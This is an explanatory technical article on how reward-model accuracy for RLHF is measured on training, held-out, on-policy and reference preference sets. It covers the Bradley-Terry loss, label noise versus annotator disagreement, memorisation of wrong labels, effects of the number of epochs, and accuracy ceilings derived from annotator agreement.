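# Measuring reward-model accuracy on training, held-out, on-policy and fixed reference preference sets

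## What reward-model accuracy measures

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards answers people like. They need a learned score because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The usual measure of a reward model's quality is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy also depends on the pairs and who labelled them, so the same reward model can have very different accuracies on different preference sets.

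### Preference pairs and the uses of a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one of them as preferred. In the typical process that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paid annotator talks with a model, sees two candidate replies and marks a preference on a graded scale. Anthropic's early interface had eight grades, so annotators could not mark a tie. Training then discards most of that detail and keeps only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Some datasets start instead from ratings of single responses and pair the highest-rated one with a random lower-rated one. When a program can check the answer, as with some maths problems, developers can do without annotators. They use a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The label records only which response was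 the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

Most reward models are built by adding a linear head to a language model. The head is a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the result an explicit reward model. They contrast it with an implicit reward model, which computes the score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the response. Accuracy is defined the same way for both.

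In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model under training) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average score $r$ of the policy's responses $y$ to prompts $x$, minus a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Best-of-N sampling leaves the weights alone. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

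### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability that the label goes one way or the other. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores, the reward margin, enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. For a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the training loss is

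$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs.

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 1.8 and response B a score of 0.6. The margin is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that an annotator prefers A. The loss is 0.26 if the label favours A and 1.46 if it favours B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin equals the probability the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. The unexpected label therefore produces a gradient more than three times as large as the expected one, whether it is a valuable correction or an annotator's mistake. Because the loss treats both the same way, the model can memorise wrong labels.

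The loss also keeps falling as the margin widens, even once the model ranks a pair correctly. Widening the margin from 1.2 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.26 to under 0.01.

### Pairwise accuracy

Accuracy keeps the order and drops the rest. Razin and colleagues define it, for a finite set $S$ of preference pairs, as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big),$$

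where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A tie earns half a point, the average return on a coin toss, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%. Not everyone counts ties this way. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give credit for a tied score only where the two responses are also tied in true quality. With finely graded scores exact ties are rare and the choice hardly matters, but it can matter a good deal for a judge that hands out whole marks from 1 to 5.

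Accuracy depends on the sign of each margin but not on its size. Take three pairs on which one reward model has margins of +0.01, +0.02 and −6, and another has +4, +3 and −0.1. Both models have an accuracy of 67%, but their average losses are 2.46 and 0.27. Best-of-N sampling also depends only on the order of the scores. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the size of the scores too, so two models with equal accuracy can train a policy quite differently.

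Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that mislabeled training data can shrink a reward model's average margin much faster than it lowers accuracy. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin halved with 16% of the labels swapped for a model of 86 million parameters, and with 33% swapped for one of 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped.

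An accuracy percentage also needs its chance level beside it. Random scoring gets 50% on pairs. Some benchmarks present one correct response among four and count a success only if the correct one gets the top score, so chance is 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues chose this format for *RewardBench 2* (2025) partly to leave more room between the random baseline and strong models. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) reports both kinds of figure.

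Pairwise accuracy can't be converted exactly into four-way accuracy. Suppose a reward model compares the correct response with three wrong ones for each prompt and gets 80% of the comparisons right. It then makes an average of 0.6 mistakes per prompt. If no prompt has more than one mistake, 60% of prompts fail and four-way accuracy is 40%. If every prompt with a mistake has three, only 20% fail and four-way accuracy is 80%. A model with 60% four-way accuracy may therefore be better than one with 70% pairwise accuracy, despite the lower figure.

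### The two coordinates of an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure means little unless we know how the prompts and responses in the set $S$ were chosen and who, or what program, labelled them.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of pairs. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tests this on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, with language models that ranked responses by the probability they gave them. Agreement with the labels was high on the subsets about code and lower on those about safety, refusals and adversarial prompts. The average over RewardBench therefore depends on how many pairs of each type it contains. For RLHF, pairs of the current policy's own responses to the training prompts are especially relevant. Razin and colleagues, in the paper on good teachers, point out that the reward model scores only these responses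 during reinforcement learning, so accuracy on other models' responses can mislead.

Accuracy on the same pairs also depends on the labels. In Wu's study, fifty online participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators reported for the dataset. A reward model that matched the participants' choices perfectly would score only 56.1% against the existing labels. Labels don't have to come from human preferences. For different parts of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used programs that check whether a response obeys an instruction, pairs of language-model judges that had to agree, and manual verification.

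The four sets that developers most often use differ on these coordinates as follows.

| Set | Prompts and responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The pairs the reward model learned from | The labels it learned from, errors included |
| Held-out | New pairs, collected in the same way | Usually the same annotation process, with the same kinds of error |
| On-policy | Both responses sampled from the policy being trained | New labels for each new policy, from people, a judge model or, in simulations, a known reward |
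| Fixed reference | An unchanging set, usually of responses from other models | Whatever the builders chose: people, judge models, checking programs |

Labels are "clean" if a stronger procedure than ordinary annotation checked them, or if an experimenter computed them from a known reward. Any of the four sets can have clean labels. An experimenter who deliberately corrupts a fifth of the training labels can still score the model on the same pairs against the original labels, and the model's accuracy may differ greatly between the two sets of labels. "On-policy" also has a looser sense. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use it for responses from the current family of models, which may include an earlier checkpoint. A reward model can be accurate on an earlier checkpoint's responses and less accurate on those of the policy that later training produces.

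### What "noise" covers

Papers on reward models tend to call every defect in a label "noise". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for example, lists annotator disagreement, subjective judgment and cognitive biases together as causes of annotation error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats ambiguous preferences separately, but its description of label noise still includes both mistakes and disagreement. Random errors, systematic errors and real disagreement should have separate names because they respond differently to more labelling and affect measured accuracy in different ways.

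A random error occurs when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. Majority voting corrects most of these errors. If five annotators each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs. Experimenters simulate random errors by flipping labels at a chosen flip rate, usually with the same probability for every pair. Real errors are probably less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and gives estimated noise rates for public datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%, though an estimate that high probably includes a good deal of disagreement. Which pairs are mislabeled matters as well as how many. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal almost vanished, while swapping the 30% with the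 largest margins left it mostly intact.

More votes do not correct a systematic error, because the votes are biased in the same direction. Length is the best-documented case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language-model annotator told to favour length reproduces 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. Preferring the longer answer is not always an error, since it is sometimes more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user, and connects reward models' reliance on these features to their training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that a dataset with prompts from both sides of an issue still teaches a reward model to favour agreement,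 because annotators may favour whichever stance the user has signalled.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish these errors statistically. Influences on annotators that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if the annotators never influence one another. They hypothesise that working under sustained stress causes such a shift in annotators, but there are no data on this yet. The general point holds without that hypothesis. If the annotators of the held-out pairs share a bias with the annotators of the training pairs, learning that bias raises a reward model's held-out accuracy.

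When annotators really disagree, neither has made a labelling error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref with four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 with three to five. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt had influenced over 75% of the disagreements. For example, one person wanted 50 words on gold and silver necklaces and another wanted 350. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

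A flip rate doesn't apply to pairs on which people's preferences differ, since neither response is the wrong one. These pairs still limit accuracy. If 60% of people prefer A, no reward model can agree with more than 60% of individual votes on that pair in the long run. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this split with a small margin, since a margin of 0.41 corresponds to a probability of 60%. But Zhang and colleagues found that trained reward models gave similar margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's vote.

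*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates labeling errors from disagreement. It treats a label as an error if the chosen response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, and as disagreement if annotators give different grades but keep the same order. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover the people in Zhang's data who disagreed about the order itself. It also requires more than a binary label for each pair. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally released only combined labels, and a single label doesn't show whether it reflects a mistake, a shared bias or a minority preference.

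## How a reward model comes to fit wrong labels

Most preference pairs have a single label, which the training loss treats as correct. A reward model can fit a wrong label by learning a pattern that happens to agree with it, such as a preference for longer answers, or by memorising the pair. It can fit many systematic errors by learning a pattern they share, but random errors share no pattern, so the model has to memorise them one by one.

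### Why memorising lowers the loss

Suppose that 20% of the labels, at random, point to the wrong response, and that a reward model has learned a rule that always identifies the better one. Let the model give the better response the same margin $m$ in every pair. Its average loss on the training labels is

$$L(m) = -0.8\,\ln\sigma(m) - 0.2\,\ln\sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, a margin of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With a wider margin, the extra loss on the wrong labels would outweigh the gain on the right ones. A model that relies on the rule alone therefore can't get its loss below 0.50, even though it ranks every pair correctly. To go lower, it has to treat individual pairs differently. If it memorises every label and gives every chosen response a margin of 4, the loss falls to 0.02.

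*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proves a general version of this for models that score single responses. The expected loss is a weighted sum of the loss against the true label and the loss against wrong labels, with the latter weighted by the probability of a label error. The paper concludes that minimising this sum forces the model to overfit the wrong labels, but this doesn't follow from the sum alone. The loss in the example above also includes wrong labels, and its minimum still ranks every pair correctly, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Overfitting arises because each pair has only one label, and a large network can keep lowering the loss on that pair by adjusting its scores almost independently of the others.

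The gradients suggest that a reward model learns shared patterns first. Before training, the margins are close to zero and every label produces a gradient of about 0.5. If 80 of 100 labels are correct, they push the shared rule one way with a total gradient of 40, while the 20 wrong labels push it the other way with a total of 10, so the rule improves quickly. Once the margins reach 1.39, each correct label produces a gradient of 0.2 and each wrong label one of 0.8. Each group's total is then 16, and the rule stops changing because the two cancel.

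But these opposing gradients cancel only on features that many pairs share. When a feature, such as an unusual phrase, appears in only one pair, no other pair offsets its gradient. Further training therefore changes the scores of individual pairs, and the gradient is four times as large for each wrongly labelled pair as for each correctly labelled one. The margin on a mislabelled pair shrinks, changes sign, and then grows in the wrong direction.

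A reward model mostly fits wrong labels after the first epoch, or pass through the training data. During the first epoch, it computes its loss on each pair before training on it, so it cannot have memorised that pair's label. In the second epoch, the loss on each pair reflects whatever the model retained from the first time it trained on that pair. Memorisation should therefore cause a sudden drop in training loss at the start of each new epoch.

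Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or not to Grok*, credit Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) with showing that neural networks easily fit random labels. A random label has no relation to its input, so a network can fit it only by memorising. A reward model trained on preference labels chosen by coin toss could likewise approach 100% training accuracy, but it would rank new pairs no better than chance.

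### True accuracy on the training pairs

If the flip rate is known, training accuracy bounds how many training pairs the model actually ranks correctly. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have wrong labels and the model has 99% training accuracy, so it disagrees with one label. If that label is wrong, the model is right about that pair and the 80 correctly labelled pairs, for a total of 81. If that label is right, the total is 79. The model's true accuracy on these pairs is therefore between 79% and 81%.

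In general, let $f$ be the flip rate and $e$ the share of training labels that the model ranks the other way, so that training accuracy is $1-e$. As long as $e$ is no larger than $f$ or $1-f$, the true accuracy $t$ satisfies

$$1 - f - e \;\le\; t \;\le\; 1 - f + e.$$

True accuracy reaches its upper limit when the model disagrees only with wrong labels, and its lower limit when it disagrees only with right ones. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a model with 90% training accuracy can have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%, and a model with 80% training accuracy can have one anywhere from 60% to 100%.

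A model that had learned the true preference perfectly would be at the top of that last range. It would disagree with all 20 wrong labels, so its training accuracy would be 80%. If training continued until the model agreed with 99% of the labels, its training accuracy would rise by 19 points, but its true accuracy on the same pairs would fall by about 20.

The limits depend heavily on the flip rate, which developers seldom know. The estimates in *Optimal Transport* include 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 39% for HH-RLHF. At those rates, a training accuracy of 99% would mean a true accuracy of about 98% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 61% on HH-RLHF. This calculation is only an illustration, because the paper checked labels on single responses, and neither the flip rate nor the formula covers real disagreement.

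The limits also don't show how a model will do on unseen pairs. A model that agrees with 99% of its training labels may have learned a good rule and memorised the exceptions to it, or it may have learned no useful rule.

### Counterfactual memorisation

A reward model may rank a training pair correctly because it memorised the label, or because it would have ranked the pair that way anyway. To tell which, researchers can compare models that trained on the pair with models that didn't. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied this comparison to reward models. They define counterfactual memorisation as

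$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-)\mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-)\mid \text{pair left out}\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label and the averages run over separately trained models.

Suppose the models trained on a pair give its label an average probability of 0.95. If the models not trained on that pair give the label 0.90 on average, the difference is only 0.05, and the models fit the label almost as well without training on the pair. If they give it 0.30, the difference is 0.65, and the good fit comes mostly from memorisation. A difference near zero can also mean that neither group fits the label, so the researchers report both averages with the difference.

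They drew 25 subsets of the data and trained the same reward model separately on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They included or excluded all of a user's pairs together, so that a model couldn't infer a missing label from the same person's other choices. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Training changed only small added matrices, with 2% as many parameters as the original model. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that this method memorises less than updating all the weights, so full training might show more memorisation.

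The study used two datasets in which people rated answers to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from some 1,400 users. In the first turn of each conversation, the answers come from a pool of 21 models, and users score each answer from 1 to 100. The part of Community Alignment that the study used has 137,000 pairs. All its answers come from one model, and users only pick the best of four.

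The researchers deliberately trained the models for three epochs, longer than they needed. On PRISM, the training loss fell sharply after each epoch in all 25 runs. The researchers continued five runs for ten epochs, saw the same sharp drops, and concluded that the models had memorised all the data. Held-out accuracy was highest after the first epoch. By the end of the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. This fits the idea that reward models learn shared patterns first and individual pairs afterwards, though the study didn't track the two separately.

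Most pairs had a high probability in both groups of models, and pairs with high counterfactual memorisation were rare. To find out what distinguished the memorised pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by features such as length, politeness and compliance with the request. They trained a small network to predict the memorisation figures from the differences in these features between the two responses.

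The strongest predictor of memorisation on PRISM was which model wrote the responses. The reward models had learned to prefer the style of certain models, largely the ones that users also preferred. When a user had chosen the answer of a less popular model, reward models that hadn't trained on the pair did much worse. Those that had trained on it did only moderately worse, because they had memorised such exceptions.

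On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer and more complex answers, and they had to memorise the pairs in which people chose the shorter one. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen answer was typically brief and sometimes a single word. The reward models also generalised well to pairs in which people preferred compliance with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred a refusal.

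On Community Alignment, the models memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education, although they were given no information about education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which set them apart from other users. The reward models had presumably learned some pattern in the prompts and choices that was linked to that round.

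On both datasets, models fitted training pairs much better when the user's preference was strong, but preference strength made far less difference on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal reward model would learn the obvious cases from general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. This finding is harder to explain than the others, but they suggest that the models lower their loss by widening margins on pairs they already rank correctly.

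Part of the low training fit on weak preferences may have a simpler explanation than how the model uses its memory. For PRISM, the researchers included the strength of the user's preference in the loss, so training already treated weak and strong preferences differently. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and the researchers estimated preference strength from the choices of different users who saw the same responses. A weak preference in that dataset therefore means that users chose different responses, and no reward model can fit opposite labels on an identical pair.

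The measurements are also noisy, because the researchers used only five models to estimate the fit on each left-out pair. The features explained just 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. A smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results and slightly more memorisation.

These results don't show which labels are wrong, because the study had no clean labels to compare with. Mislabelled pairs should have high counterfactual memorisation, but so should correctly labelled exceptions. If the reward model has learned to prefer longer answers, it has to memorise a label that favours the shorter one, whether someone clicked on it by mistake or it really is better. The measure also misses labels that are wrong because someone preferred an answer for its length, since the model's preference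 for longer answers already fits them and it doesn't need to memorise them.

### One epoch or several

Developers have traditionally trained reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues list several earlier works that did so, including *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), a paper by Zhu and colleagues on mitigating reward overfitting. In *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its language model, Cohere found that its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The report doesn't give the size of the collapse or the settings used.

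Cohere instead trained its reward model in two stages. The first was a single epoch over about 4 million lower-quality samples that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples and a much lower learning rate. Cohere moved a sample to the first stage if an ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation.

Cohere also used soft labels, which give the probability that one response is better instead of marking a winner. For a label with probability $q$, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Cohere labeled its most trusted pairs 0.999, for a best margin of 6.9, and its most trusted ties 0.5, for a best margin of zero. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A soft label can still be wrong, but widening the margin past its best value does not lower the loss.

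Malik and colleagues got quite different results when they trained reward models for one, two and three epochs and tested them on RewardBench 2. They started from one of two language models, Tulu 3 8B SFT or Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and used two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The average benchmark scores were as follows.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
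|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu model, Tulu data | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu model, Tulu data | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu model, Tulu data | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu model, Skywork data | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen model, Tulu data | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

With the Tulu model and data, a second epoch raised the score by about three points at the two lower learning rates and lowered it by nearly three at the highest. The gains in the last two rows may be due to chance, since the paper elsewhere lists two reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs whose scores differ by 0.9. The best model for each of the 18 combinations of starting model and data had trained for two epochs in eight cases.

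The learning rate is probably the main reason the results differ. At $1\times10^{-6}$, one epoch seems to leave some shared patterns unlearned, and part of the second epoch goes into learning them. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the first epoch changes the weights a lot, so more of the second can go into fitting individual pairs. Cohere's first stage peaked at $4\times10^{-5}$, twice the highest rate Malik and colleagues tried. This comparison is rough because the effect of a learning rate depends on the batch size, and Cohere doesn't say which rate its failed second epoch used.

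The amount of data may matter too. The Tulu dataset has about 270,000 pairs and Skywork about 80,000. A pass over several million samples gives a model many more chances to learn the shared patterns than a pass over either of these, which leaves less for a second pass to improve. But dataset size can't be the only factor, since PRISM is smaller than both and its reward models still performed best after one epoch.

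Another likely factor is the consistency of the labels. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged the pairs in the Tulu dataset, and Skywork is a selection of pairs from existing collections. PRISM's labels come from about 1,400 people with different tastes. A single judge, even a biased one, tends to make similar choices on similar pairs, so a reward model can fit more of that judge's labels with general rules. With many judges, more of the remaining loss comes from individual choices that no general rule predicts.

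Finally, the test data differed. Verhoeven and colleagues tested on more data of the same kind as the training data, while RewardBench 2 has its own prompts and labels, so a second epoch could in principle improve one score and lower the other. No experiment in these three works varied learning rate, label quality and number of epochs together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. For now, training for one epoch is a reasonable precaution at high learning rates and with inconsistent labels, but as a general rule it can stop training too early.

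### Memorisation alongside generalisation

The reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study lost only two or three points of held-out accuracy, even though their loss curves indicated that they had memorised the training data. Experiments on simple arithmetic show how a network can memorise wrong labels and still work well on new examples.

Doshi and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by a fixed number such as 97. In one series of experiments, they trained on half of all possible sums and replaced the labels on 35% of those with random answers. Without any measures against overfitting, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both its training labels and the sums it had not seen. It had memorised the wrong answers for the corrupted sums and applied the correct rule to the rest.

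Doshi and colleagues also found that the network used different neurons to memorize the corrupted labels and to do modular addition. The known solution to modular addition uses periodic weights, which rise and fall like waves, so they measured how periodic each neuron's weights were and removed neurons in order. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network lost its accuracy on the corrupted labels but stayed accurate on the correctly labelled training sums and on the test sums. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, test accuracy fell while the network still reproduced the corrupted labels.

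Doshi and colleagues next added weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero and so makes it harder for the network to memorise exceptions. At suitable strengths, the network stopped memorising the corrupted labels. Its training accuracy settled at around 65%, the share of uncorrupted labels, and its test accuracy was 100%. They call this inversion, because the network did better on the test than on its training data. For the corrupted sums, it gave the correct answers instead of the labels it had trained on. This corresponds to the reward model that has 80% training accuracy and predicts the true preference perfectly.

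With too few training examples or too many corrupted labels, the network again fitted nearly all its training labels, but its test accuracy was no better than guessing. So training accuracy was close to 100% whether a network had learned the rule or only memorized the individual answers.

Wrong labels are harder to overcome in preference data than in modular addition. Random wrong answers to a sum are spread over about a hundred numbers, so the right answer is still by far the most common even when 35% of the labels are corrupted. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so flipping 35% of the labels leaves a split of 65 to 35. The corrupted sums also had no systematic errors, but preference labels can. If annotators regularly prefer flattery, a reward model will learn to favour flattery as part of its general rule, and removing what it memorised won't undo that.

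The order of learning also differs. Networks trained on modular addition typically memorise the training examples first and learn the rule much later, in a sudden jump known as grokking. A reward model starts from a language model that already represents much about the content and style of a text, so it probably learns shared patterns faster than a network trained from scratch. Preferences also lack an exact rule like the one for addition, and similar responses share many features, so memorising a wrong label on one pair may well shift the scores of others. Some loss of accuracy on new pairs is therefore more likely than in the arithmetic experiments, but we can't tell from a training accuracy of 99% how large that loss is, or whether there is any.

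## Accuracy on held-out pairs with ordinary labels

Developers keep some pairs out of training and test the reward model on them to find out whether it learned more than its training labels. This test fails if the held-out pairs overlap with the training pairs. Even with a careful split, developers still score the model against ordinary labels, which contain errors.

### What a split keeps apart

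The simplest split assigns individual pairs to training or testing at random. If every prompt has only one pair, accuracy on the test pairs measures how well the model ranks answers to new prompts of a familiar kind. A developer has to keep all the pairs labeled by some annotators out of training to test whether the model can predict new people's choices, and all the responses from some language models to test how it handles unfamiliar writing.

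*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of over 5,000 research questions, each with one pair of long reports. The researchers split it by question and made sure that every topic appeared in the training, validation and test sets. Sixteen experts took turns labelling the pairs, so the same people presumably labelled all three sets. Test accuracy therefore measures how well a model handles new questions, but not new topics or new experts.

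Splitting by pair can inflate held-out accuracy when several pairs come from one prompt. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, which gives six comparisons. A random split might put A against C in the test set and leave A against B and B against C in training. A reward model that fits both training labels scores A above B and B above C, so it must also score A above C. It gets the held-out pair right even if it has learned nothing general about quality. If the annotator was wrong to put A first, the test can count the memorised mistake as a correct prediction.

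Longer rankings leak more information about held-out pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. In 28 of them, at least one other response ranks between the two, so other comparisons can imply their order. The remaining eight are also affected, because the model has probably trained on both responses in other pairs.

OpenAI met a related problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass trains on it eight times. When the researchers instead processed all the comparisons from a prompt as one batch element, the model no longer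 overfitted and its validation accuracy was much better.

OpenAI split the data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. This also kept all the comparisons from any one prompt in the same set. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 prompts from each customer.

OpenAI tested generalisation to new annotators separately, because customers wrote most of the prompts but didn't label the responses. It divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out. Accuracy was 69.6% (±0.9) for the left-out annotators and 72.4% (±0.4) for those whose labels the models had trained on, so most of what the models learned carried over to other annotators. However, the 2.8-point drop may be smaller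 than it would be for people outside this pool, because OpenAI had selected its annotators with a screening test, given them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

### Measured accuracy under random flips

Suppose that a reward model ranks a share $t$ of the held-out pairs correctly, and that the labels are wrong at random with flip rate $f$. The model agrees with a label if both are right, which has probability $t(1-f)$, or if both are wrong, which has probability $(1-t)f$. Its measured accuracy $m$ is the sum:

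$$m = t(1-f) + (1-t)f = f + t(1-2f).$$

With a true accuracy of 80% and a flip rate of 25%, measured accuracy is $0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.65$. A perfect model would reach only 75%, so the model in this example is 10 points below the ceiling.

The formula is standard in the theory of noisy labels. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the same expression for the probability of a label after random flips. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) derives the matching correction, which rescales and shifts the error rate. A better model therefore still has a higher expected score as long as the flip rate is below 50%, but differences between models shrink by a factor of $1-2f$. With a flip rate of 25%, a four-point lead in true accuracy becomes a two-point lead in measured accuracy.

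Anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the true accuracy:

$$t = \frac{m-f}{1-2f}.$$

The estimated true accuracy is very sensitive to $f$. A measured accuracy of 65% implies a true accuracy of 75% if the flip rate is 20%, 87.5% if it is 30%, and 100% if it is 35%. At higher flip rates the formula gives a true accuracy above 100%, so either the assumed flip rate is too high or the errors are not random.

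Published figures for HH-RLHF produce such an impossible result. *Optimal Transport* estimates a flip rate of 39% for this dataset, which would put the ceiling at 61%. Yet *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports held-out accuracies of 70.8% to 72.3% for explicit reward models trained on HH-RLHF. The estimated flip rate may be too high for preference pairs, since it comes from labels on single responses. The reward models may also have learned some of the annotators' errors.

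*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sensibly treats a model score above the estimated ceiling as a warning rather than as evidence that the model is superhuman. The ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked, or the model and the ceiling may have been measured differently. The paper also splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model on the other. Otherwise, the ceiling would partly reflect random errors in the labels used to score the model.

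### Annotator agreement and the ceiling

Developers seldom know the flip rate, but many have measured how often annotators agree. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites 73% agreement between researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' earlier summarization project (2020).

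It is tempting to treat such a figure as the most that a reward model could achieve, but this is usually too pessimistic. Agreement between two annotators suffers from the errors of both, while a perfect model's agreement with one label suffers only from that annotator's errors. If each annotator errs independently with flip rate $f$, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-f)^2 + f^2.$$

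At a flip rate of 25%, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, but the ceiling for predicting either one's label is 75%. Solving for the ceiling gives

$$1-f = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

This assumes that all pairs are equally prone to error. At the other extreme, annotators might be unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A model could then predict every unanimous label and half of the others. Two annotators would agree equally often, so the ceiling would equal the agreement rate. For independent labels from one population of annotators, the true ceiling lies between these two values.

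| People compared | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training annotators | 72.6% | 72.6% to 83.6% |
| InstructGPT, separate annotators | 77.3% | 77.3% to 86.9% |
| Summaries, researchers | 73% | 73% to 83.9% |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators | 63% | 63% to 75.5% |

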